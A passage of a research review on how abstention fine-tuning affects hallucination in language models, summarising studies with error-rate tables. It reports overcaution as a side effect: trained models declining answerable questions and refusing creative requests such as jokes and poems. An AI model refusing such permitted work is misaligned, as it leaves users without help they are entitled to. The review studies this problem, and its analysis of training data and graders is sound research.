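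When it had no information about a person, this model gave high probabilities to particular wrong answers. Its predictions were worse than if it had matched each answer's probability to how common that answer is, which is the best a model can do without such information. The false confidence appeared as soon as the model began to learn facts about individuals. The model was still less confident about people absent from its training data than about people in it, so its probabilities gave some indication of what it did not know. Learning facts therefore brings some tendency to fabricate, before any abstention training.

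When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned the model on new people, its knowledge of the original ones collapsed within a few hundred steps, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the training data recovered part of the loss but did not prevent the initial collapse. Fine-tuning on people the model had seen only rarely did not cause this collapse, and it raised accuracy on that group from about 50% to nearly 70%.

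The new biographies used the same kinds of sentences as the original ones, so a change of format cannot explain the loss. Similarly, in Kaplan and colleagues' control, switching to short answers did little harm to well-known facts. The timing of the loss differed between the studies. In the question-answering experiments, accuracy fell as the model learned the new facts, so stopping early helped. In Zucchet and colleagues' much smaller model, the loss came before the new facts were learned, so stopping early would have left the model with the loss but without the new knowledge.

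### How far the damage spreads

The measured harm elsewhere can depend on how closely the test resembles the training prompts. In *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025) taught a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model about invented people, then fine-tuned it on questions about their birth years, death years, degree subjects and universities. The baseline model was fine-tuned only on questions about people it knew. When they made one kind of question about unknown people instead, accuracy on that kind fell by more than half, and accuracy on the other kinds and on real-world questions fell by less.

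Even a few unknown facts did serious harm when the training data contained no known facts of the same kind. In an abstention dataset, a few answered questions on a topic the model knows nothing about might therefore do disproportionate damage.

Dang and colleagues also separated the effects of wording and meaning. They trained the model on a reasoning task about unknown people and tested it on variants of that task. Accuracy fell by 25.6% on the original task, by 17–19% on variants with similar wording, and by 6–7% on variants with different wording. Keeping the original meaning made only a small difference. A test that reuses the phrasing of the training prompts will therefore tend to show more harm than one with new phrasing.

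The two teams disagree about where in the model the damage occurs. Dang and colleagues found that learning unknown facts weakened the model's attention to the person's name, and that a penalty on changes in the attention layers' output reduced the loss of accuracy. Zucchet and colleagues found stable attention patterns and reproduced the same kind of forgetting in a small network with no attention layers. Their models and tasks differ too much to settle the question. Dang and colleagues' simple remedy was to save the known facts for the end of training, where those facts made up 20% of the data. This brought accuracy close to the baseline, while the same data in random order did worse.

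### Long answers and the effect of abstentions

The link between unfamiliar facts and false statements also appears in longer answers. In *Stick to What You Know*, Becker, Kemmler and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on general assistant conversations. They split each training answer into claims, tested whether the original model could recall each one, and rewrote the answers to make three versions of the dataset with different shares of known claims. All three versions used the same prompts, each with 1,777 answers and 302 abstentions. The researchers then asked each model for biographies of 500 people and descriptions of 500 other subjects, and checked the claims against outside sources.

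| Share of known claims in training | Abstentions on biographies | Supported claims in biographies | Abstentions on descriptions | Supported claims in descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 214 | 51.8% | 97 | 84.7% |
| 50% | 13 | 39.5% | 45 | 78.7% |
| 0% | 4 | 39.1% | 22 | 79.0% |

By the published counts, the biographies from the model trained only on known claims contained about 2,500 unsupported claims, against about 6,500 for the model trained on an even mixture of known and unknown claims. Much of that difference comes from the first model's 201 extra abstentions. If it abstained mostly on obscure people, this would also raise the share of supported claims in the biographies it did write. Raising the share of unknown claims from half to all made little further difference, whereas the relationship in Gekhman and colleagues' experiment was linear. The three training sets also differed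 in length, from 16.5 claims per answer in the all-known version to 12.6 in the all-unknown one, and Becker and colleagues ran this comparison on only one model.

The same 302 abstention examples led to 214 abstentions in one model and 4 in another, because the ordinary answers in their training data differed. Adding abstentions to a dataset full of unfamiliar claims may therefore have little effect, and the ordinary answers would be the more likely cause of any extra fabrication.

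Gekhman and colleagues replaced every unknown answer in their half-known, half-unknown training set with "I don't know". After 50 epochs, the model attempted 55.6% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right, the same accuracy per attempt as at the early stopping point. With the original answers, it attempted every question and got 38.8% right. The replacement thus greatly reduced fabrication on the kinds of question the model was trained on. Wrong answers fell from 61% of all questions to about 21%, while correct answers fell from 38.8% to about 34%.

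## Experiments that change the target answer for unfamiliar questions

In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) argue that the target answers for unfamiliar training examples determine how a fine-tuned model responds to other unfamiliar questions. This could explain the effect of Gekhman and colleagues' "I don't know" labels. If this argument is right, the effect of abstention training depends mostly on which questions developers pair with "I don't know".

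### The default-response hypothesis

A pretrained model already links familiar questions to their answers, so fine-tuning can fit those examples easily. For unfamiliar questions it has no such link, but it can still reduce its training error by learning what sort of answer usually goes with them. Kang and colleagues call the result an intelligent "blind guess":

P_unf = the P that minimises Σ L(P, sᵢ)

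- The sum covers only the unfamiliar training examples.
- P is a list of probabilities for the possible answers, and it is the same for every question.
- sᵢ is the training signal for example i, which is a target answer in supervised fine-tuning and a reward rule in reinforcement learning.
- L is the loss, which is high when P fits the signal badly.

In supervised fine-tuning, the best P matches how often each target appears. If 70 of 100 unfamiliar examples have the target "I don't know" and the other 30 each have a different name, P_unf gives "I don't know" a probability of 70% and each name 1%. The hypothesis is that the model's predictions move towards P_unf as questions become less familiar.

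Kang and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 7B with MMLU, a set of exam questions with four options, A to D. They counted a question as unfamiliar if the original model gave the right letter a probability below about 70%. In one training set, the targets were spread evenly over the four letters. The other differed only on unfamiliar questions, where half the targets were B and half were C.

Both models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's probabilities approached 25% for each letter, and the second model's approached 50% for B and 50% for C, even when the right answer was A or D. A general bias toward B and C would have shown up on familiar questions too, so the second model must have had some internal signal of which questions were unfamiliar. The conference version of the paper (Kang, Wallace and colleagues, 2025)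 adds supporting experiments with another model, Mistral 7B.

### Where the abstentions go

The researchers then used TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. They sampled 12 answers to each question from the original model and called the question unfamiliar if more than six were wrong. They made three training sets.

| Training set | Target on familiar questions | Target on unfamiliar questions | Behaviour as test questions become less familiar |
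|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | True answer | True answer | More wrong answers |
| Targeted abstentions | True answer | "I don't know" | More abstentions |
| Scattered abstentions | True answer or "I don't know", at random | True answer or "I don't know", at random | No change in how often the model abstains |

The targeted and scattered sets contain equal numbers of "I don't know" labels, so only the placement of the labels can explain the difference between the two models. Scattered labels teach the model how often to abstain, but not which questions to abstain on.

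An invented example shows the effect on error rates. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 questions are familiar to the model and 400 are not, and that it correctly answers 90% of the familiar questions it attempts and 10% of the unfamiliar ones. Suppose also that each kind of abstention training makes it abstain on 400 questions.

| Training set | Right | Wrong | Error rate per question | Error rate per attempt |
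|---|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 580 | 420 | 42% | 42% |
| Targeted abstentions | 540 | 60 | 6% | 10% |
| Scattered abstentions | 348 | 252 | 25% | 42% |

Scattered abstentions reduce the model's correct answers by 232 and leave its attempts as unreliable as before, but they don't make it fabricate more. According to the default-response account, even badly placed abstentions replace some guesses.

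The TriviaQA test is less exact than the multiple-choice one. It sorts answers into right, wrong and "I don't know", so it shows what kind of answer the model falls back on, but not whether its wrong answers follow the frequencies in P_unf. Both tests also used held-out questions from the same source as the training questions, so they provide little evidence about what a model trained to abstain on trivia would do when asked about case law or for a biography.

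### When guessing pays

In reinforcement learning, P_unf is the response that earns the highest average reward over the unfamiliar examples. Kang and colleagues compared two reward rules that gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. One rule gave 0 for abstaining, and the other gave −3.

If the model is right with probability p, the expected reward for answering is:

2p − 3(1 − p) = 5p − 3

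Answering has an expected reward of 5p − 3, which is +0.5 at 70% confidence and −0.5 at 50%. When abstaining earns 0, answering has the higher expected reward only if p exceeds 60%. When abstaining earns −3, answering has the higher expected reward for any p above zero. A blind guess among four options has an expected reward of −1.75, which is worse than 0 but better than −3.

As expected from the arithmetic, models that were not penalized for abstaining increasingly abstained on unfamiliar questions, and models that were penalized for it increasingly guessed. Before this reward training, the researchers had fine-tuned all of the models to abstain on 50% of the multiple-choice questions and 40% of the trivia questions, so the difference in behavior came from the later reward.

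### Graders that guess, and longer answers

The same method is harder to apply to long answers because the target has to leave out the unfamiliar details and keep the familiar ones. Kang and colleagues instead used a reward model, a second model that scores answers. It gave an answer +2 for each claim it classified as true and −3 for each it classified as false, so including a claim raised the expected score only if the claim had more than a 60% chance of being classified as true.

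A reward model can also be given claims that are unfamiliar to it. The researchers found that reward models trained with unfamiliar examples that were all true gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general, and so would reward fabrication. Reward models trained with unfamiliar examples that were all false gave such claims low scores.

They therefore compared two graders for biographies and for plots of books and films. The standard one learned from answers by GPT-3.5, which contain true claims that Llama 2 does not know. The "conservative" one learned from answers by Llama 2 itself, whose unfamiliar claims are mostly false. The share of true facts in the final models' answers was:

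| Training | Biographies | Plots |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 47% | 45% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, standard grader | 53% | 54% |
| Plus reinforcement learning, conservative grader | 64% | 80% |

The model trained with the conservative grader gave at least as many true facts as the supervised model, and far fewer false ones. When asked for the premise of *Sam and Friends*, the supervised model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy, while the model trained with the conservative grader described a series of short films featuring puppets. In a long answer, a model can default to a vaguer sentence instead of abstaining fully. This experiment trained the models directly on long answers, so it doesn't show whether abstentions learned on short questions carry over to long answers.

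### Abstentions based on another model's knowledge

Developers often fine-tune a small model on data from a larger one. Wee and Baghdadi (2024), in *Exploring the Knowledge Mismatch Hypothesis*, tested what happens when that data includes abstentions. They asked LLaMA models with 7 and 13 billion parameters the same TriviaQA questions. For each model they made a training set that kept the answers it got right and replaced the rest with "I don't know". They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model on each set, for one to five epochs, and tested it on 17,524 new questions. Averaged over the five training lengths, the results were:

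| Labels based on | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" | Error rate per question | Error rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own knowledge | 7,043 | 704 | 9,777 | 4.0% | 9.1% |
| The larger model's knowledge | 7,830 | 1,491 | 8,202 | 8.5% | 16.0% |

The larger model's labels produced between 44% and 234% more wrong answers at every training length, but they also produced more right answers. On average, the trained model gave about 1,570 more answers, split evenly between right and wrong, so the extra wrong answers came from abstaining less rather than from a loss of knowledge.

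Wee and Baghdadi attribute the drop in abstentions to the larger model's labels, which contained fewer "I don't know" targets because that model knew more. The rise in wrong answers could therefore come from having fewer abstention targets or from having them on the wrong questions. A control could separate the two by using the small model's own labels and replacing abstentions with true answers until both sets had the same number of abstentions. The study also has no version trained without abstentions, so it shows that abstention labels work worse when they don't fit the model's knowledge, but not that they are worse than having none.

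### Errors about familiar subjects

The default can help only if the model treats the question as unfamiliar. A model may have learned a lot about a famous person and still be wrong about where that person studied. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) separates false answers that draw on what the model associates with a subject from false answers with no such basis, and suggests that abstention training is much less effective against the first kind.

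Researchers fine-tuned models on 1,000 questions that had produced baseless errors, with refusals as targets, and 1,000 that the models had answered correctly. The models learned to refuse other questions that led to baseless errors, but they refused only about 28% of the questions where the error drew on familiar associations, or 33% in the researchers' other training set-up. The training failed to remove the remaining fabrications, but these results aren't evidence that it added any.

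### Replacing answers in general instruction data

Testing whether a model knows the facts needed for a general instruction, such as a request to explain photosynthesis, is harder than testing it on trivia. Wan, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Verification to Nip Hallucination in the Bud*, had GPT-3.5 write a short reference text and three multiple-choice questions about that text for each training instruction that required facts. They counted an example as unfamiliar unless the model being tested answered all three questions correctly. They then compared four ways of treating the unfamiliar examples.

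Wan and colleagues used GPT-4 to check whether the fine-tuned models' answers conflicted with reference facts. They call the share of conflicting answers the "hallucination rate". The table shows this rate for WizardLMEval (a test of general instructions) and TruthfulQA (questions about common misconceptions).

| Treatment of unfamiliar examples | Pythia 7B, general | Pythia 7B, TruthfulQA | Llama 2 7B, general | Llama 2 7B, TruthfulQA |
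|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original answer | 73.6% | 85.1% | 49.5% | 63.8% |
| Add the reference text to the prompt | 73.3% | 86.2% | 45.5% | 59.0% |
| Remove the example | 70.2% | 82.8% | 46.5% | 54.3% |
| Replace the answer with an abstention | 68.4% | 60.0% | 47.0% | 49.2% |

The most useful comparison is between removing the unfamiliar examples and replacing their answers with abstentions, because neither version teaches the model unfamiliar facts. On three tests of general instructions, Llama 2's fabrication rates differed by less than half a percentage point between the two versions, while Pythia's were 2 to 3 points lower with abstentions. Both models also did better on TruthfulQA with abstentions. These results don't show the clear increase in fabrication that would be expected if learning to abstain made models invent more in their other answers.

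That conclusion depends partly on how Wan and colleagues counted abstentions. On one test, the percentages for the abstention models don't fit the number of questions behind the other rows, which suggests that the researchers excluded abstentions from the total and reported errors per attempt. A flat error rate per attempt would be stronger evidence against a side effect than a flat rate over all questions, because extra abstentions could hold the second rate down.

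Becker and colleagues, whose experiment on the share of known claims appears above, also tested a complete method for rewriting instruction data. They asked the original model five questions about each factual claim in a training answer and sampled two replies to each question. They kept the claim if replies to at least two questions supported it and replies to no more than two questions contradicted it. For example, they removed the true statement that dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe, because the model answered 27% all ten times. If too little of an answer remained, a rewriting model replaced it with an abstention, which happened in 302 of 3,467 examples.

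After ordinary fine-tuning, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen model abstained on 4 of 500 biographies, and 36.0% of its claims were supported. After fine-tuning on the rewritten data, it abstained on 252, and 56.2% of its claims were supported. Most of these abstentions were well placed, since for 224 of the 252 people, fewer than 40% of the ordinarily fine-tuned model's claims were true.

Abstaining on hard cases accounted for only part of the improvement. On the 248 people that both models wrote about, the average number of false claims fell from 15.6 to 8.0, while true claims fell from 14.7 to 10.3. The share of claims that were false therefore fell from 51% to 44%. On 22 of those people, however, the model trained on rewritten data made more false claims than the ordinary one. In a separate test on other subjects, it wrongly said that the Pokémon Glaceon has wings.

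The model also declined more often on kinds of questions that were not in its training data. For questions about invented concepts, the share it declined rose from 44% to 66%. But the share of its abstentions that were mistakenly given to answerable questions also rose, from 21% to 29%.

The clearest side effect was false abstention. The rewriting model had mistakenly substituted abstentions for answers to some creative requests, including "Tell me a funny joke!" The fine-tuned model then declined 30 of 541 prompts in a test of instruction following, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative work. It did about as well as the ordinary model on the prompts where it showed no sign of refusing. The false abstentions are the spillover that the theory of learning dynamics predicts, and they involve no false statements.

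When Becker and colleagues trained a model on their half-known, half-unknown dataset, which included 302 abstentions, it was slightly more accurate than the ordinary model, both in biographies (39.5% of claims supported, against 36.0%) and in descriptions of other subjects (78.7%, against 76.6%). They did not design the experiment for this comparison, and the training answers also differed in length and content, so these small gains may be unrelated to the abstentions. But there is no sign that adding abstentions to unfamiliar answers made the model's other output less accurate.

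### Training on what the model believes

Another way to avoid unfamiliar targets is to train a model on its own answers. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) reported an early result in favour of this. When Llama 2 7B wrote biographies, 39.1% of its claims were correct, rising to 55.4% when it could consult retrieved documents. After fine-tuning on the biographies written without documents, 37.9% of the model's claims were correct, compared with 35.7% after fine-tuning on the more accurate set.

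The gap was much larger in preference training. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred examples were the biographies written with documents and the rejected ones were the model's own, but rose to 41.6% when both came from the model and an automatic fact-checker picked the preferred one.

Lin and colleagues then fine-tuned Llama 2 70B on general instructions, using the model's own answers for factual requests and human-written answers for everything else. The resulting model made 19.5 false claims per biography, compared with 26.8 when all the training answers were human-written. True claims fell less, from 21.1 to 19.9. But when Becker and colleagues applied this method, called FLAME, to their smaller Qwen model, 34.0% of the claims in its biographies were supported, slightly below the 36.0% from ordinary fine-tuning. Becker and colleagues suggest that the model's own answers contain false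 claims, and that training on them may reinforce those claims.

The experiments in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) help explain the disagreement, because they vary the source of the text and the choice of claims separately. The researchers fine-tuned three models of about 7 billion parameters on biographies, plots or medical definitions, taken either from Wikipedia or from the model's own output. They filtered the claims and equalised how many each training answer contained. To find out which claims a model "believed", they trained a simple classifier to predict from its internal activity whether a claim was true. If no claims survived the filter, the target became an abstention. For Mistral 7B on biographies, the results were:

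| Training text | Claims kept | Supported claims | Abstentions | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 29.6% | 1.2% | 63.1 |
| Wikipedia | No filter for belief | 54.9% | 26.9% | 10.1 |
| Wikipedia | Believed by the model | 66.9% | 32.2% | 10.6 |
| Model's own | Random | 53.4% | 28.5% | 12.5 |
| Model's own | Supported by Wikipedia | 69.5% | 27.6% | 11.2 |
| Model's own | Believed by the model | 76.6% | 29.3% | 10.5 |

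Training on the model's own text with claims chosen at random worked about as well as training on Wikipedia. Across the three models and three subjects, it did better in six of the nine cases and worse in three. Self-written text therefore has no reliable advantage without filtering, which fits Becker and colleagues' result with FLAME. Filtering for belief gave the highest accuracy in all nine cases, beating the Wikipedia check by 0.1 to 8 points, even though it left more false claims in the training data.

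Even with random claims, accuracy rose by 24 points, while answers shrank to a fifth of their original length and abstentions became common. Comparisons among the fine-tuned models are therefore fairer, because those models abstained at similar rates and wrote answers of similar length.

The researchers also tested Mistral and Llama 2 on subjects absent from their training data. Mistral's accuracy on biographies rose from 29.6% to 68.6% after training on believed claims about plots, and it abstained on 44.5% of answers. When it was trained on medical definitions instead, its accuracy rose to 56.8% and it abstained on only 3.1%. Accuracy can therefore improve on a new subject with or without many abstentions.

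Accuracy also rose in most of the other combinations, but Llama 2 got worse at plots after training on medical definitions. With definitions checked against Wikipedia, its accuracy fell from 47.4% to 38.2%, and it abstained on 36.2% of answers. With believed claims, its accuracy fell by only one point. The larger drop would be expected if learning to abstain on one subject caused fabrication on another. But the researchers did not train a control on the same definitions without abstentions. Llama 2's accuracy on plots also fell further, to 25.8%, after training on Wikipedia's own plot summaries, and it then abstained on only 6.5% of answers.

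## Experiments that train models to abstain or refuse

In most experiments, abstention training reduces wrong answers outside the training data as a share of all questions asked. The share of attempted answers that are wrong usually falls too. In one controlled comparison, however, adding "I don't know" targets raised both error rates. The most consistent side effect is false abstention, where models decline questions they could have answered correctly.

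### The standard recipe

The standard method keeps the answers a model gets right, replaces the ones it gets wrong with "I don't know" and fine-tunes the model on the mixture. The best-known version is R-Tuning, by Hanning Zhang and colleagues. According to *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2024), R-Tuning tests the model on each question only once, so a lucky guess counts as knowledge.

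Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, reduced that risk by sampling ten answers to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions from the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They turned the samples into training data in several ways:

- "Absolute" keeps a correct answer if at least one of the ten samples was right, and otherwise uses an abstention.
- "Confidence" uses the same labels but begins each answer with the model's success rate, as a number or in words.
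- "Multisample" makes ten training examples from each question. Every correct sample stays and every wrong one becomes an abstention, so a question the model gets right nine times in ten yields nine answers and one "I don't know".

They also trained a control on the same 8,000 questions, with the true answers in place of the abstentions.

### Scores that leave out new errors

Yang and colleagues compare each trained model with the original, question by question, and summarise the changes in two scores. The prudence score covers questions that the original model did not answer correctly and the trained model still doesn't:

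prudence = abstentions / (abstentions + wrong answers)

The over-conservativeness score covers questions that the original model got right:

over-conservativeness = abstentions / all questions the original model got right

Their overall honesty score is the average of prudence and (1 − over-conservativeness). A model that never abstains scores 0 on both prudence and over-conservativeness, so its honesty score is 50%.

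Neither score penalizes a model for giving a wrong answer to a question it got right before training. Suppose the original model gets 60 of 100 questions right. After training, it abstains on 6 of those 60 and gets 54 right. It abstains on 20 of the other 40 and gets 20 wrong. Its prudence is 50%, its over-conservativeness is 10% and its honesty is 70%. If it instead gave false answers to all 54, total errors would rise from 20 to 74, but all three scores would stay the same.

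Yang and colleagues acknowledge this omission. They attribute the omitted errors to forgetting, which they want to keep separate from dishonesty, and they use overall accuracy to monitor it. But accuracy also falls when a model abstains on a question it could have answered, so it cannot be used to count the new errors. Those errors are among the most important results for testing whether abstention training increases fabrication.

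### Results on familiar and unknowable questions

Two of the test sets in *Alignment for Honesty* avoid this problem, because the original model could answer almost none of the questions in one and almost all of those in the other. The first contains 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023, which could not have been in the model's training data. The second contains 1,000 questions that the model generated and answered correctly.

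| Model | Prudence on TriviaQA | Over-conservativeness on TriviaQA | Prudence on unknown papers | Correct on familiar questions | Abstentions on familiar questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Original, with a prompt that permits abstention | 33.8% | 12.5% | 28.9% | 96.8% | 1.5% |
| Control trained on true answers | 0% | 0% | 0% | 87.7% | 0% |
| Absolute | 47.7% | 9.9% | 34.2% | 95.9% | 8.0% |
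| Confidence in numbers | 61.1% | 12.4% | 87.3% | 96.0% | 5.1% |
| Confidence in words | 58.9% | 10.7% | 79.9% | 96.8% | 3.6% |
| Multisample | 67.7% | 15.9% | 86.2% | 96.2% | 9.4% |

Some rows add up to more than 100% on familiar questions because a few replies expressed ignorance and then gave the right answer, and the researchers counted these as correct.

On the unknown papers, the control answered every question, presumably almost always wrongly. The Absolute model gave wrong answers to about two thirds of the questions, and the other three abstention models did so for 13% to 20%. The error rate per attempt is not very informative here, because nearly any attempt to answer an unknowable question is wrong.

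On familiar questions, the control got 12.3% wrong. The abstention models failed to answer correctly on at most 4.1%, including some abstentions, so their error rate per attempt was no higher than about 4.5%. They did much better than the control, whereas they should have done worse if abstention training made models fabricate about things they know.

The control is not ideal, however, because about a quarter of its training questions had answers that the model could hardly have known, and Gekhman and colleagues found that training on such answers is harmful by itself. Comparing the abstention models with the original model avoids this problem. Without any training, adding a prompt that permits abstention lowered the original model's accuracy on familiar questions to 96.8%. The abstention models scored between 95.9% and 96.8%, so training lowered accuracy by at most about one point more than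 the prompt did.

False abstention was more noticeable on a third test, which used unambiguous questions from real web searches. The Multisample model abstained on 24.4% of the questions that the original model had answered correctly, compared with 15.9% on TriviaQA. Ratings of general helpfulness, on requests such as summaries and creative writing, hardly changed for the two abstention models tested this way. Those ratings don't count false statements, so they don't show whether the models fabricated more in longer answers.

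### Two kinds of conflicting label

Zhu and colleagues give two reasons why the standard recipe makes models abstain too often. The first, "static conflict", arises when a model is trained to answer one question and abstain on another that it represents similarly. For example, a model might be able to name the author of *Emma* but not the author of *Evelina*. If its internal representations of the two questions are almost identical, training it to abstain on the *Evelina* question also makes it more likely to abstain on the *Emma* question, as Ren and Sutherland's formula predicts.

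To measure static conflict, the researchers took each question labelled "I don't know" and found the most similar question that kept its answer. They counted the pair as a conflict if the cosine similarity of the two representations exceeded 0.97 (the maximum is 1). These conflicts were common in several combinations of model and dataset.

In *Purging the Gray Zone*, An, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier to predict from a model's internal activity whether it would answer a question correctly. The classifier's predictions were barely better than chance on the tenth of training questions closest to its dividing line. They then fine-tuned Qwen3 8B on different quarters of the data. The model's combined score for answering known questions and abstaining on unknown ones was 77.6 after training on the clearest quarter and 73.2 after training on the most ambiguous quarter. Conflicting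 labels therefore matter, but the model kept most of its ability to abstain even when trained on the most ambiguous questions.

The other problem, "dynamic conflict", arises because the labels reflect what the model could answer before training. Fine-tuning can make stored knowledge easier to retrieve, so a question the model originally got wrong may become answerable partway through. The target is still "I don't know", so further training on it teaches the model to withhold an answer it could get right.

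Zhu and colleagues looked for this by first training Llama 3 8B only on questions it already answered correctly and confidently. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, the model had initially given the right letter a probability below 50% on 5,175 questions, and that probability rose for 69% of them. On TriviaQA, the equivalent figure was 12% to 23%, depending on the amount of training. These figures overstate the conflict because they count any increase, even one from 10% to 12%, which does not make a question answerable.

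### Does removing the conflicts help?

Zhu and colleagues' method, CRaFT, drops "I don't know" examples if the model's accuracy on them rises during the trial training. It then keeps the answered questions on which the model is most certain and the abstentions on which it is least certain. CRaFT produced fewer right answers than the standard recipe in seven of eight comparisons, though it should have produced more if conflicting labels were the main cause of false abstention. On MMLU, Llama 3's right answers fell from 63.9% with the standard recipe to 53.3% with CRaFT, while its wrong answers fell from 21.6% to 9.6%. The answers the model still gave were more reliable, largely because it abstained more.

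Selecting examples by certainty alone, which targets only the static conflict, raised the share of right answers on open questions. But for Llama 3 on Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches, right answers rose by 5 percentage points and wrong answers by 16, so most of the abstentions this method removed had been preventing errors. The two conflicts are plausible causes of false abstention, but these results don't establish how much false abstention they explain. Neither conflict teaches a model to state falsehoods, because the misplaced target in both cases is an abstention.

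### Errors outside the training data

Zhu and colleagues also report right and wrong answers on datasets they did not use for training, so both error rates can be calculated. They trained models on TriviaQA and tested them on Natural Questions, and trained others on MMLU and tested them on ARC, a set of multiple-choice science questions. The control was trained on the same number of randomly chosen examples, with their original answers. Each cell in the table gives the error rate per question, then the error rate per attempt.

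| Model and test | Original | Prompt that permits abstention | Control trained on answers | Standard abstention recipe | CRaFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, Natural Questions | 70.7% / 70.7% | 38.6% / 65.0% | 50.2% / 73.3% | 27.6% / 63.0% | 22.4% / 58.6% |
| Llama 3 8B, Natural Questions | 59.7% / 59.7% | 38.6% / 55.4% | 48.5% / 69.8% | 25.6% / 59.8% | 27.5% / 59.1% |
| Llama 2 7B, ARC | 46.0% / 46.0% | 35.7% / 44.6% | 45.5% / 45.5% | 38.1% / 40.6% | 35.9% / 39.6% |
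| Llama 3 8B, ARC | 19.5% / 19.5% | 14.4% / 18.1% | 19.7% / 19.7% | 16.2% / 16.9% | 12.7% / 14.6% |

The standard recipe had lower error rates than the control, both per question and per attempt, in all four cases. Compared with the original model, it lowered the rate per question in all four cases and the rate per attempt in three. In the fourth, Llama 3 on Natural Questions, the rate per attempt stayed at about 60%.

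In that exception, the trained model answered 42.8% of the questions, with 17.2% right and 25.6% wrong. The original model would have had the same two figures if it had withheld answers at random until it reached the same coverage. Either the trained model learned nothing useful about when to abstain on these questions, or it learned something but also lost knowledge. The control was wrong on 69.8% of the questions it attempted, which makes some loss of knowledge likely, but only question-by-question results could distinguish between the two explanations.

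Whether training appears to increase errors also depends on the baseline. On ARC, the standard recipe produced more errors per question than the prompt that permits abstention, but also more correct answers, because the trained models attempted more questions. A developer who replaced the prompt with this training would therefore see more errors, but no sign that the attempted answers had become less reliable.

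*Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) proposes a fairer comparison. Developers can make the original model abstain too by discarding any answer whose confidence falls below a threshold. They can then adjust the threshold until the original model answers the same share of questions as the trained one, and compare the two models' errors. If the trained model makes more errors, training has either made its answers worse or made it worse at choosing which questions to answer. This is harder to see when the original model answers everything.

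### Narrow training data and the amount of abstention

Models can lose many more correct answers outside the training data than inside it. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* used R-Tuning to train two models on Pararel, a set of fill-in-the-blank prompts about relations between people, places and things, then tested them on other kinds of factual questions.

| Test | Llama 3 8B correct, before → after | Qwen 2.5 7B correct, before → after |
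|---|---|---|
| Pararel (training task) | 48.8% → 40.5% | 44.1% → 31.8% |
| TriviaQA | 68.4% → 26.3% | 51.7% → 15.1% |
| Natural Questions | 37.1% → 10.8% | 27.6% → 4.5% |
| SciQ (science exams) | 65.3% → 14.6% | 68.8% → 19.9% |

The paper's combined scores suggest that most of the lost answers became abstentions, but they don't give the number of wrong answers precisely enough to show whether the error rate per attempt rose. The models seem to have learned to abstain on questions that looked unlike those they were trained to answer. Goldberg's narrow-cue argument would suggest the opposite failure, in which a model learns to abstain on one subject and keeps guessing about others.

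A smaller result supports the same conclusion. In *Stemming Hallucination in Language Models Using a Licensing Oracle*, Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) trained a Gemma model with the R-Tuning recipe and found that 56.7% of its abstentions were warranted (its abstention precision). They call this barely better than chance, although the chance level depends on the share of test questions that called for an abstention. In a separate run, they fine-tuned a model on facts, and its accuracy fell from 16.7% to 8.5%.

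An and colleagues tested whether adding more abstention targets increases wrong answers. They kept the training set at 20,000 TriviaQA questions and varied the share labelled "I don't know". As that share rose, both right and wrong answers became less common on TriviaQA and on three datasets not used for training. The effect was strong on TriviaQA and SciQ and weaker on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, whose questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4. Errors were counted per question asked, so the fall could come entirely from answering less often. The result still rules out a large rise in false answers on these tests, because any new errors were fewer than the errors that abstention prevented.

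### Errors that abstention training misses

Abstention training works best on a model's errors about subjects it hardly knows. After refusal training in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Llama 3 8B refused 82% of new questions that had led to baseless errors, but only 28% of those where the error drew on familiar associations. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had answered correctly, so its refusals were no better than chance at separating errors about well-known subjects from correct answers.

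Training on the familiar-subject errors instead barely helped with those errors, and the model then refused only 23.5% of the questions that led to baseless errors. The researchers think this is because the model's internal activity is similar when it recalls a fact and when an association misleads it, so the training examples have no common feature for it to learn.

This limits what abstention training can do for the most popular subjects. In the top third of subjects by Wikipedia views, the original model was right 52% of the time, made errors from familiar associations 14% of the time and made baseless errors 34% of the time. If the refusal rates above applied to this group and the model's remaining answers didn't change, right answers would fall from 52% to about 37% of all questions, and wrong answers from 48% to 16%. The error rate per attempt would fall from 48% to 31%. Errors from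 familiar associations would grow from 29% to 62% of all errors, even though the model made no new ones. A user might then notice that the model's mistakes had become more plausible and wrongly conclude that training had caused them.

How well abstention transfers also varies between models. An and colleagues tested models on questions about invented entities. After R-Tuning, Llama 3 8B abstained on 98.3% of these questions, compared with 78.4% when the researchers only prompted it to admit uncertainty. Qwen3 8B abstained on 78.2% after R-Tuning and on 85.9% with the prompt alone. Qwen's lower rate after training may not mean that it fabricated more, because the researchers counted a reply as an abstention only if it contained "I don't know". A reply that correctly said the entity does not exist would therefore count as a failure to abstain.

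### Controls that teach no new facts

Asaria, Salomone and Gandhi (2026), in *Can a Model Catch Its Own Hallucinations for Free?*, trained their control on the model's own answers, right or wrong, so that it would learn no unfamiliar facts. Their abstention method also needs no answer key. It takes the average log-probability that the original model gives to the tokens in its answer, and uses "I'm not sure" as the target when that average is low:

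confidence = (1/m) × Σ log p(tᵢ | question and earlier tokens)

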